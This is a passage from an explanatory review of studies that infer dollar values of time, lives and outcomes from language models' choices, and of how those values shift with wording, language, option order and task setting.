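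Some of the other choices do not fit any fixed threshold. DeepSeek V3 tended to reject exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, although it accepted much smaller amounts. Most models were also reluctant, in at least one scenario, to take money for no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious, as people also do.

Cedro and colleagues also changed the wording of the waiting prompt. Writing it in the first person lowered GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the price in all six, and Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recover facts they have stored but cannot recall directly. If these six models had stored an official price of time, reasoning might have raised their answers towards it, but their answers moved further away. The comparison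 is loose because Calderon and colleagues' result concerns models built to reason, which these six were not.

The language of the prompt had the largest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price was €11.09 in English, €16.34 in French, €29.99 in Dutch and €5.94 in Chinese. Recall could produce such differences, since text in different languages contains different prices. But it is a poor explanation for the prices above €1,000 for an hour's wait, which Llama gave in Chinese and Mixtral gave in Dutch and Chinese, because no official hourly price is anywhere near that.

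### Travel time for a driver

*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) is the study that comes closest to matching published human values. It reused the questions from a US survey published in 2001, in which drivers ranked 13 ways of making the same trip. The options ranged from a free 40-minute drive among trucks to a 10-minute drive without trucks for $4. GPT-4o ranked them 60 times for each combination of an imaginary driver's income, sex, age, education and reason for travelling.

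Yan and colleagues used a rank-ordered logit to turn the rankings into prices. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. The value of time is the coefficient on minutes divided by the coefficient on cost.

GPT-4o's average was $7.92 an hour, or 0.295 of the driver's hourly income. The 2001 survey's range is $6.02 to $10.56 an hour after adjusting for inflation, or 0.14 to 0.26 of income. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's trade-off between time and money is very similar to people's. The federal price of $21.80 is almost three times GPT-4o's average, but they point out that the 2001 survey's values were also lower than official ones, probably because of the survey's design.

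The match depends heavily on the prices in the question. Yan and colleagues ran the experiment again with higher tolls and the same travel times, so that saving an hour cost more on average. They published a regression for each set of tolls, from which one can calculate the value of time for a particular driver. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, commuting and earning $25 an hour, the original tolls give

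exp(1.368 + 0.029 + 0.221 × ln 25) ≈ $8.20

where ln is the natural logarithm. The other regressions give much higher values for the same driver:

| Average cost of saving an hour in the options | Value of an hour for this driver |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (the survey's own tolls) | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $19 |
| $29.10 | $26 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $40 |

The inferred value changes with the tolls, as it does to some extent in studies of people. A model that applied a stored hourly price would have given much the same value in every row. With tolls between those in the third and fourth rows, GPT-4o would have matched the federal price instead of the survey. The comparison with the survey also mixes price levels, because the human range is adjusted for inflation while GPT-4o chose among the original tolls. With tolls about one and a half times as high, this driver's value is above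 the human range.

The results on income also suggest that GPT-4o does not follow the official method of calculation. The Department of Transportation assumes an income elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% higher income makes time 1% more valuable. By that method, a driver who earns $50 an hour should value time 3.3 times as highly as one who earns $15. GPT-4o's values for these drivers were $8.77 and $6.74, so the first was only 1.3 times as high as the second. Its elasticity stayed below 0.3 with every set of tolls. Human elasticities are higher, according to Yan and colleagues.

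GPT-4o valued business trips only about 12% to 17% more than leisure trips, while the federal price for business travel is 71% higher than the price for local personal travel. The model evidently did not multiply the income in the prompt by an official percentage. It could have started from a typical value of time and adjusted it slightly for each driver, which would also explain why its values vary so little with income.

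### One hour in 193 countries

If a prompt doesn't give the user's income, a model can adjust for income only by using what it learned in training. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, tested five newer models with prompts of this kind. They added the user's country to the waiting prompt from Cedro and colleagues and offered $1 to $25, in 50-cent steps, for a one-hour delay. They tested all 193 UN member states in three wordings.

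Every model required the highest average payment for users in Europe, and four of the five required the lowest for users in Africa. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted an average of $1.10 for users in African countries and $6.30 for users in European ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the averages were $2.30 and $6.60.

He and colleagues then checked how well a straight line predicted each model's amounts from three published measures. R² is the share of the variation between countries that the line explains.

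| Model | R² with mean income | R² with output per person | R² with patience in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Mean income is average daily income or spending, from World Bank data. Output per person is adjusted for local prices, and the patience score comes from surveys about waiting for money. The three columns cover different numbers of countries, but when He and colleagues used the same 83 countries for all three, mean income was still the best predictor for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

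The results for those two models fit the idea that they calculate the price from a quantity they recall. The prompt gives only the name of each country, so the differences between countries must come from something the model learned in training. Economists often value time as a share of earnings, a connection that He and colleagues suggest the models picked up from text on the subject. Such a model would recall an input to the price, like the earlier example of a model that multiplies wages and risks, and the resulting amount need not appear in any document.

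The recalled information may not be income figures, though. Wages, rents and meal prices all rise with a country's income, and a rough sense of which countries are rich would also produce a high R². GLM-5.2's amounts for Africa were almost all at the $1 minimum, so the experiment cannot show whether its choices distinguish poor countries from very poor ones.

A researcher could test the income explanation by separately asking each model for every country's mean income. If a model calculates compensation from income, its compensation should follow its income figure even where that figure is wrong. The researcher could also invent a country, state its mean income, and check whether the compensation falls on the same line as for real countries.

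The other three models' prices depended more on wording. Mistral Large 3's average price for each continent was roughly $9 to $18 under two of the wordings, but under the third its price was $25 for all 193 countries. The model may not have accepted $25, because that was the highest offer and He and colleagues recorded any higher price as $25. It may have chosen to wait only for a much larger amount, or not for any amount.

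Claude Haiku 4.5's average for European countries, $20.70, is close to the US official price of $21.80 only by coincidence. The average combines results from the third wording, which reached the same $25 limit in most countries, with lower results from the other wordings.

### What a match or a miss can show

The table compares each study's results with the nearest published figure and with the effect of changing the question.

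| Study | Published figure | Models' figure | Effect of changing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusens and colleagues | HK$437 for club access | HK$849 to HK$1,874 | A shorter description halves the price |
| Cedro and colleagues | About $44 for an hour of waiting | €0.20 to €11.09 | Asking for reasoning lowers one price by 93% |
| Yan and colleagues | $6.02 to $10.56 for an hour of driving | $7.92 | Higher tolls raise one driver's value from $8 to $40 |
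| He and colleagues | Mean income, not a price | Follows income closely in two of five models | Another wording gives $25 in every country |

In each study, changing the question moved at least one model's price by about as much as the gap that a comparison with published figures is meant to explain. A match or mismatch with a published figure under a single wording is therefore weak evidence.

Even if GPT-4o's $7.92 had been stable across tolls, its match with the 2001 survey would not show whether the figure came from recall or from preferences similar to those of the people surveyed. These explanations are harder to tell apart for inferred prices than for stated ones, because a researcher can search documents for an exact stated figure such as "$7.4 million", while an inferred price has a margin of error and may be consistent with several published figures.

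A mismatch between the inferred price and a published figure is more informative than a match, but only about that figure. Gemini's HK$849 for club access is good evidence that its choices were not based on the survey's HK$437. Gemini may still have stored HK$437, or used other stored prices. The researchers could easily have asked the models about each published figure directly, then checked whether models that knew a figure made choices that implied a price closer to it.

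### Why lives and legal harms may be different

Everyday goods have so many prices that a model is unlikely to memorise any one of them exactly. Hotel room prices change every night, and no single figure for a harbour view appears beside the same phrase in thousands of documents, the way official values for preventing a death do. The poor match with the Hong Kong survey is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would repeat $14.2 million for a life. The results on time are more relevant because an hour of travel also has official prices, though these are probably quoted less often than the value of a statistical life.

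For everyday goods, recall and a value ordering also tend to predict the same answers, because shops cannot charge much more than buyers will pay, and so market prices roughly follow people's preferences. Fines and settlements do not follow preferences in this way, so pairs where the two predictions differ should be easier to find among legal harms than among hotel features.

A laptop study reported in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) suggests that models may do better where market prices are plentiful. GPT-3.5's estimates for extra storage and memory, which computer shops commonly sell, were 64% to 90% of what people would pay. Its estimate for a built-in projector, a feature with few market prices, was about three times too high. Recalled shop prices would explain the difference, but so would a general lack of text about such projectors. The later GPT-4o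 gave estimates similar to people's.

Finally, developers train models to be careful about harm, which may affect choices about lives more than choices about hotel rooms. Mixtral, for example, refused €1,000 for an electric shock at only 10% of the user's pain tolerance, but accepted almost any payment for leaving the user hungry for an hour. A model that treats a harm as forbidden has no finite price for it, so its choices cannot be compared with a published figure.

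## A comparison with survey results that were not yet public

A model's inferred price may agree with a published survey because the survey was in the model's training text. Researchers can rule this out with an unpublished benchmark, meaning human survey results that became public only after the model was trained and tested.

An easier check is to ask the model whether it remembers a published survey's results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) did this with the 2022 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. It asked three models ten times per question for the published distribution of answers, and told them to give it only if they recalled it. They replied every time that they did not. The paper acknowledges that the models could still have seen individual responses in training. They could also have stored figures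 that they could not recall on request.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, therefore require that forecasts made from text have no "training leakage" between the model's training data and the researcher's sample. *AI Forecasting*, an early study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, came close to meeting this condition. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy remained high for unpublished experiments. However, these effects were differences in responses between experimental conditions, not prices.

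### The life-story survey

Abdel Haq and colleagues applied the same logic to the trade-off between income and length of life. They used 28 template stories of three to five paragraphs. Each story describes a fictional person's whole life, including work, family, hobbies and cause of death. An example in the paper, which the researchers left out of the experiment, describes a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

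The researchers paired stories about people of the same sex and varied five features at random:

| Feature | Variation |
|---|---|
| Age at death | Any whole number from 60 to 90 |
| Annual household income | From two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical amount for the occupation |
| Year of birth | Set by the age at death and a year of death from 2000 to 2019 |
| Hardship at work | A sentence added to one story in a quarter of the pairs |
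| Good health before the final illness | A sentence or clause added to one story in a quarter of the pairs |

One respondent might therefore read about a pastor who earned $40,000 and died at 85, while another might read about the same pastor earning $70,000 and dying at 64. This variation let the researchers separate the effects of income and lifespan from the appeal of the rest of the story.

Americans took the survey online in March and April 2025. Each saw six pairs of lives and chose the one they would prefer for themselves from each pair. Many returned about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one repeat. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair or failed checks for AI use. The AI checks matter here because chatbot answers would make people look more like language models. The sample, weighted to match the US adult population, had 2,907 respondents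 and 29,748 choices.

GPT-5.4 then received the same pairs, each in a separate conversation. Its instructions described it as an adult American. In the direct-choice version, it answered with a single letter. In the other version, it reasoned at a medium setting before answering.

The model's training text could have included descriptions of the survey but not its results. A seminar abstract, *Living Large or Long?* (Luttmer, 2024), described the method without giving any numbers. The public registration, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), gave the ranges of ages and incomes but no findings. The researchers tested the version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, and their paper came out that spring.

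### Agreement with people's choices

Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22 (61% agreement minus 39% disagreement). GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time for direct choice and 68% with reasoning, correlations of 0.33 and 0.36, so the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

People answer inconsistently and disagree with each other, which makes another person's choice a poor predictor, so this result doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated the effects of inconsistency and disagreement in three steps.

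They estimated noise from the repeated pairs. Suppose that a respondent answers at random with probability ν and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers to the same pair are then related only if neither is random, so their correlation is (1 − ν)². The human correlation was 0.489, which gives

ν = 1 − √0.489 ≈ 0.30

People therefore behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 9% when it chose directly and 6% when it reasoned first.

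The researchers next looked at disagreement between people. If noise were the only cause, the correlation between two different people would have been 0.489, but it was 0.217. The researchers attributed the gap to real differences in preference and estimated that, on average, 80% of people preferred one story in a pair and 20% preferred the other.

Finally, they calculated how well a model would do if it always identified the majority's preference. For direct choice, the expected correlation with a random person is

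0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.38

The first two factors are the shares of non-random answers from people and the model, and 0.59 is the majority's share minus the minority's. The actual correlation was 0.33, or 86% of this maximum (0.59 and 86% were both calculated from unrounded numbers). With reasoning, the percentage was 92%. Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret these percentages as the probability that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority preference. They assume that it otherwise guessed and was right half the time, so its underlying preference would match the majority's for about 93% of pairs without reasoning and 96% with it.

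The standard errors on these estimates are about 12 percentage points, so the 86% could be as low as 63% or as high as 100%. Much of the model's advantage over another person comes from its consistency, which would help any predictor that usually picks the majority answer.

### From coefficients to money

A model could predict most choices correctly and still put the wrong price on an extra year of life. To estimate such prices, the researchers regressed whether a respondent chose a given story on the differences between the two stories in log income, log age at death and the other varied features, plus a term for each template that captured the appeal of everything else in it. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the income coefficient gives the feature's value in terms of income, much as dividing by the price coefficient does for hotel rooms. Random answers shrink all the coefficients by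 the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio.

Because income and age at death are in logarithms, the ratio of their coefficients compares percentage changes. In an invented example, the coefficient is 1.2 for age at death and 0.3 for income, a ratio of 4, so a life 1% longer is worth about as much as an income 4% higher. For someone who would otherwise die at 80 with an income of $60,000, one more year is 1.25% more life, which is worth about 5% more income, or $3,000 a year.

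The paper gives each coefficient only as a multiple of the human one, so readers can compare the model with people but cannot calculate what a year of life was worth to respondents in dollars. For direct choice, the multiples were 1.84 for longevity and 1.27 for income, so GPT-5.4's valuation of longevity was 1.84 / 1.27 ≈ 1.45 times the human one. If people valued the extra year at $3,000 a year, as in the example, the model's valuation would be about $4,350. With reasoning, the ratio was 2.02 / 0.89 ≈ 2.27, which would make the valuation about $6,800.

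GPT-5.4's valuation of hardship at work was 32% below the human valuation with direct choice and 75% above it with reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues stress that they could not reject equality with the human value for either direct-choice valuation. This is weak evidence of a match, since the 95% interval for longevity runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it. Human responses to good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

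The template terms let us compare the model with people across all 28 templates. A template with a value of 0.5 is as attractive as the average template with its log income raised by 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, this is like raising an income of $60,000 to about $99,000. The researchers plotted the model's template values against people's. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between templates were worth the same to both. The slope was 1.00 for direct choice and 1.28 with reasoning. The human values explained 84% of the variation in the model's values for direct choice and 58% with reasoning. The researchers think the exact 1.00 is probably a coincidence.

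Reasoning therefore improved predictions of people's choices but made the valuations less accurate. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs the model to a story's most noticeable features, while trading years against income may depend more on intuition. Reasoning could also have led the model to recall published estimates of the value of a longer life. Four sample summaries of its reasoning mention marriage, work, income and age at death but no such estimates, though all four concern the same pair of stories.

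### Results for other models

The researchers repeated the experiment with six older or smaller OpenAI models. The last two columns show how far each model's valuations were from the human ones.

| Model | Correlation with a random person | Slope of template values | Longevity | Hardship at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | 1.00 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.36 | 1.28 | +126% | +75% |
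| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 1.30 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.90 | −72% | +34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 1.02 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.64 | −51% | −45% |
| o3 | 0.36 | 1.76 | +42% | +76% |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | 1.12 | +21% | +65% |

The two small GPT models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, had the lowest correlations and undervalued longevity most. But models that predicted choices better did not reliably produce more accurate prices. GPT-4o came closest to the human value of longevity, although its choices were less predictive than GPT-5.4's. GPT-4o's training cutoff was long before the survey, so copying is even easier to rule out.

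The models' highest valuation of longevity was about eight times their lowest, and only the human data show which models were close to the survey results. Ludwig and colleagues argue that, without a human validation sample, the choice of model or prompt can dramatically change an estimate.

Telling GPT-5.4 about each respondent did not help much. The researchers added age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version they also added the person's attitudes to things like money, risk and long life. The correlation with people's choices barely changed in most versions, and template values generally became less accurate. The model seems to represent typical Americans in a way that it cannot easily adapt to individuals.

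All these models come from one developer, and results might differ for models from other developers. No independent replication or published reply appears to exist. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine open-weight models differed substantially on preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), which used a different kind of survey experiment, found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but not consistently their size.

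### What the model could still have recalled

GPT-5.4 could still have learned from decades of research on the trade-off between income and length of life. Murphy and Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* that gains in life expectancy after 1900 were worth over $1.2 million to a representative American in 2000. The abstract of *The Value of Life in General Equilibrium* mentions estimates that longer lives are worth about as much as income growth. The model could also have learned from official values for preventing a death. A model that had learned from this material could trade income for years of life at a sensible rate without having seen the new survey.

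However, a model's answers can differ from people's even on a subject with extensive published research. For example, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-4 discounted delayed rewards considerably more than people do.

The template values are harder to attribute to recalled prices, because nobody publishes a price for a life of folk music and cowboy boots. A model could, however, match them by favouring whichever story sounds happier. That shortcut would not produce a realistic trade-off between $10,000 and three years of life, but knowledge of published research might. So neither result alone rules out both explanations, and recall could more easily explain the trade-off, which is the result closest to a price.

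A survey whose results differed from published estimates would be a stronger test, for the same reason that discordant pairs are useful. The Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at $611,000, or about $12,200 a year if spread over 50 years without discounting. Suppose a new survey implied $3,000 a year, as in the invented example. A model whose choices implied about $3,000 would be following people's answers rather than the official figure, while one near $12,200 might have recalled the official figure. Abdel Haq and colleagues compare the model with their own survey but not with earlier estimates.

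The training text of models trained after spring 2026 may include the life-story results, so testing those models requires a newer survey. For the March version of GPT-5.4, one candidate is the survey in *For Shorter or Poorer*, dated 20 March 2026. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy asked 20,000 people in seven countries about accepting poverty in exchange for a longer life, and the average response implied accepting at most about two years in poverty for one more year of life. A researcher would first have to check that no earlier draft with these results had been online.

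### Predicting people's values and having an ordering

GPT-5.4 has no household income or human lifespan, so when it was told that it was an adult American and asked which life it preferred for itself, it was in effect predicting what such a person would choose. It can do this without sharing that person's preferences, just as an insurance analyst can predict what customers will pay for cover without sharing their priorities. Abdel Haq and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing whether a model's choices carry information about human preferences.

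The distinction matters for the regression of stated prices on published prices and non-monetary choices. If a researcher obtained the scores v by asking a model to play an American, the scores would measure the model's beliefs about what Americans value. A positive c would then show that these beliefs predict the model's dollar answers, not that the model has its own value ordering.

Experiments without an assigned role come closer to measuring such an ordering. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. Every model was risk averse, but how much varied by developer. The models ranked investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers moved an option or added a clearly worse one. Even these defaults could come from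 training text, since much investment advice recommends caution.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But a stable ranking of tasks does not imply a stable ranking of income and years of life.

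Researchers could adapt the life-story experiment to test this. They could first ask a model to make the life-story choices as a typical American. Then, without assigning it a role, they could ask it whether to fund a public programme that lengthens people's lives or one that raises their incomes. Americans would need to answer the programme question too, because people may choose differently for others than for themselves. If the model matched people on the stories but consistently differed from them on the programmes, that would suggest that it has its own ranking of values, separate from its predictions of people's answers. If it matched them on both, it might share their ranking or might still be predicting their answers.

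## Whether rankings and dollar amounts agree with each other

A model's dollar answers can express a ranking of outcomes only if the model has one. Researchers can test for a ranking without asking for prices, by checking whether the model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single order. They can then check whether its dollar amounts are also consistent with each other.

Choices based on memorised prices would also fit a single ranking, so consistent answers are no evidence against recall. If the answers are inconsistent, however, they can't all come from a single stored price list.

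### Fitting a ranking to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

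They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more the choices favour it. Their Thurstonian model treats utility as varying randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. This works much like the logit model, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

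Such utilities fit larger models' choices better, and those choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities in the same way to seven newer models' choices about policies and about saving the lives of different groups. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

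Larger models also had utilities more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, a model learns its ranking from documents too, though not necessarily from documents that contain prices.

### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as N units of a good, such as a number of lives saved in one country. They fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

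U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a sets how quickly utility rises with quantity. The quantities at which two goods have equal utility give the exchange rate.

In an invented example, preventing N broken legs has a utility of 0.5 · ln N + 1, and saving N hours of queueing has a utility of 0.5 · ln N − 2. Preventing one broken leg therefore has a utility of 1. Saving hours of queueing has the same utility when 0.5 · ln N = 3, which is at about 400 hours.

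Small differences in utility become large differences in quantity because the last step reverses a logarithm. When the square root in the choice formula is 1, a utility difference of 0.25 only moves a choice from 50% to 60%. But if the fracture's utility were 0.25 higher, the exchange rate would rise from about 400 hours to about 670. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same increase in utility would multiply the exchange rate by 12. A ranking can therefore stay the same while the exchange rates change severalfold.

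GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten lives in the United States to one in Japan. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Published VSLs tend to be higher in richer countries, because people there can pay more for safety, so GPT-4o probably did not get its ranking of nationalities by recalling them.

### Money as a measuring stick

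Some of these experiments also included outcomes of the form "You receive $X to use however you want". The paper's first author later described them as a measuring stick, a common set of outcomes that made the other utilities more precise. Including dollar amounts made it tempting to calculate a price for a life, though that was not their purpose.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who had rerun the published code described one such choice by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Given a choice between $30 and saving one person from a terminal illness, the model chose the money with 68% probability, which, taken literally, values a life at less than $30. But when the commenter reversed the order of the options, the model chose to save the person almost every time.

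The first author tried the same prompt, found that the model chose the rescue more than 95% of the time, and pointed out that nearly all the money outcomes ranked at the bottom of the full list. The commenter had seen the same ranking in the reruns and did not dispute it. In the commenter's further attempts, the model sometimes chose the money about 60% of the time and sometimes chose the rescue about 90% of the time.

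The commenter objected mainly to the wording of the question. GPT-4o mini's explanations suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news and not assuming that the person would die if it chose the $30. When the commenter spelled out that consequence, the model chose the rescue more than 99.9% of the time with the options in either order.

Spelling out the consequences also shrank GPT-4o's exchange rates. In the commenter's rerun, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. It still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese lives, and Japanese lives above American lives. The first author agreed that the models have no single utility function and added that reasoning before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one.

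None of these results gives a usable dollar value for a life. If a model chooses a rescue over nearly every sum, its choices show only that it values the rescue more than those sums, and any higher price comes from extending a curve beyond the data. The money was also a gift to a language model, which cannot spend it. Offering the same sum to a road safety budget would be closer to the trade-off described by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

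### The same choice in different settings

People usually ask a model to value something as part of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, and also with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in one of seven world regions and gaining or owing up to $100 million. The models reasoned briefly before each choice.

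The overall ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average across the five models, 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

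Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. For a human life compared with $1 million or $100 million, the largest was 1.89 times the smallest. They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one setting to another.

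The change in dollars could be much greater than that, because these are ratios of utilities, not dollar amounts. Suppose utility is zero at $1 and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in money. A life with 1.1 times the utility of $1 million would then be worth about $4 million, and one with 1.2 times the utility of $1 million would be worth about $16 million.

Some of the variation is noise, since the largest of five imprecise ratios will always exceed the smallest. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the variation. In a related experiment, where Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness of the output.

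If a model based its dollar value for a life on one memorized official figure, its exchange rate should be about the same in every setting. But a model might reproduce different figures for a news article and a Reddit post. It could also be predicting what a typical Reddit user would choose, as GPT-5.4 predicted what an American would choose in the life-story experiment. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects.

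The published data, which contains more than 1.2 million choices, would suit a test of recalled prices. A researcher would only need to ask the same models for the dollar value of preventing a death. If a model answers $14.2 million but chooses preventing one death over receiving $100 million, its stated price doesn't match its choices. The comparison would be imperfect because the $100 million is a gift to the model, not public spending.

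### An order that appears only in averages

Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the resulting choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averaging can create a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets of choices. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety.

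Seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model judged all the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. The model followed the ranking with at least 90% probability for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

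The 40% failure rate is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because a single cycle among the 35 possible triples is enough to fail a set. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail. Random choices would produce a complete ranking of seven items in only about one of every 416 sets. The results are roughly compatible with the low rate of cycles in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested.

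The effect of option order is harder to dismiss. Swapping the two options changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models showed a neat ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

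Mazeika defends averaging by arguing that a model with no preference still has to pick something, so always picking "A" may indicate indifference. That is plausible for wrongs of similar severity, such as those within each of Wasson and colleagues' sets. It is a poor defence when swapping the order takes the model from a near-100% probability of choosing one option to a near-100% probability of choosing the other. A test of recall relies on discordant pairs, and researchers should form these only from goods whose ranking is the same in both orders.

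### Rankings and behaviour

A consistent ranking may still have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having models write essays, grant proposals, technical incident reports, and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three other models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which piece of work was better.

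Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, because work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make an effort. Harmful causes also had an effect, as work for them won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice task are not evidence of incentives that affect other behaviour. The result fits that conclusion but does not show that the rankings are meaningless. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the cause, so a model may prefer some causes without doing worse work for the others. A translator may likewise care which charity receives a donation but translate equally well for all of them.

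Other evidence suggests that the type of question matters. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated three models' preferences from 15 economic choice tasks and from three games about shared resources. The estimates from the choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. A model can therefore have fairly stable priorities that a standard set of questions fails to measure.

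### Two ways to ask for a price

A model's ranking can be stable even if its dollar amounts don't agree with one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they agree by asking models for the same values in two ways. Every prompt described what a user cares about, such as keeping the fare low, so the models were estimating what that user would pay.

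An item question asks for the most the user would pay for one thing, given without a price. A pair question gives two offers with listed prices and asks how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer is better at the listed prices, and a negative one means its price would have to drop for the user to be indifferent.

To compare the answers, Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's worth to the user is the value of the item minus its price. If item x has value U(x) and price p, and item y has value U(y) and price q, the answer to the pair question should be

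[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Consistent answers meet two conditions. Under the item condition, the answer to the pair question should match the amount calculated from the answers to two item questions. Under the path condition, going from one offer to another through a third should give the same total as going directly.

Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $400 for a slow flight and $500 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $300 and the fast one costs $350. These numbers are invented.

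| Method | Calculation | Advantage of the fast flight |
|---|---|---|
| Two item questions | ($500 − $350) − ($400 − $300) | $50 |
| One pair question | Direct answer | $90 |
| Two pair questions, through a third flight | $30 + $45 | $75 |

The item condition fails by $40, about 12% of the average listed price, and the path condition fails by $15. All three methods still favour the fast flight. If the direct answer had been −$20, the preference would have reversed, and a booking program's choice of flight would have depended on which kind of question it asked.

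A model with a stable valuation of its own would meet both conditions, but so would a model that took every answer from one stored price list and subtracted the listed prices correctly.

### How six models performed

Ford and colleagues used flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each. In late July 2026, they asked each of the six models 300 questions 15 times, a total of 4,500 calls per model, and put every question in a separate conversation.

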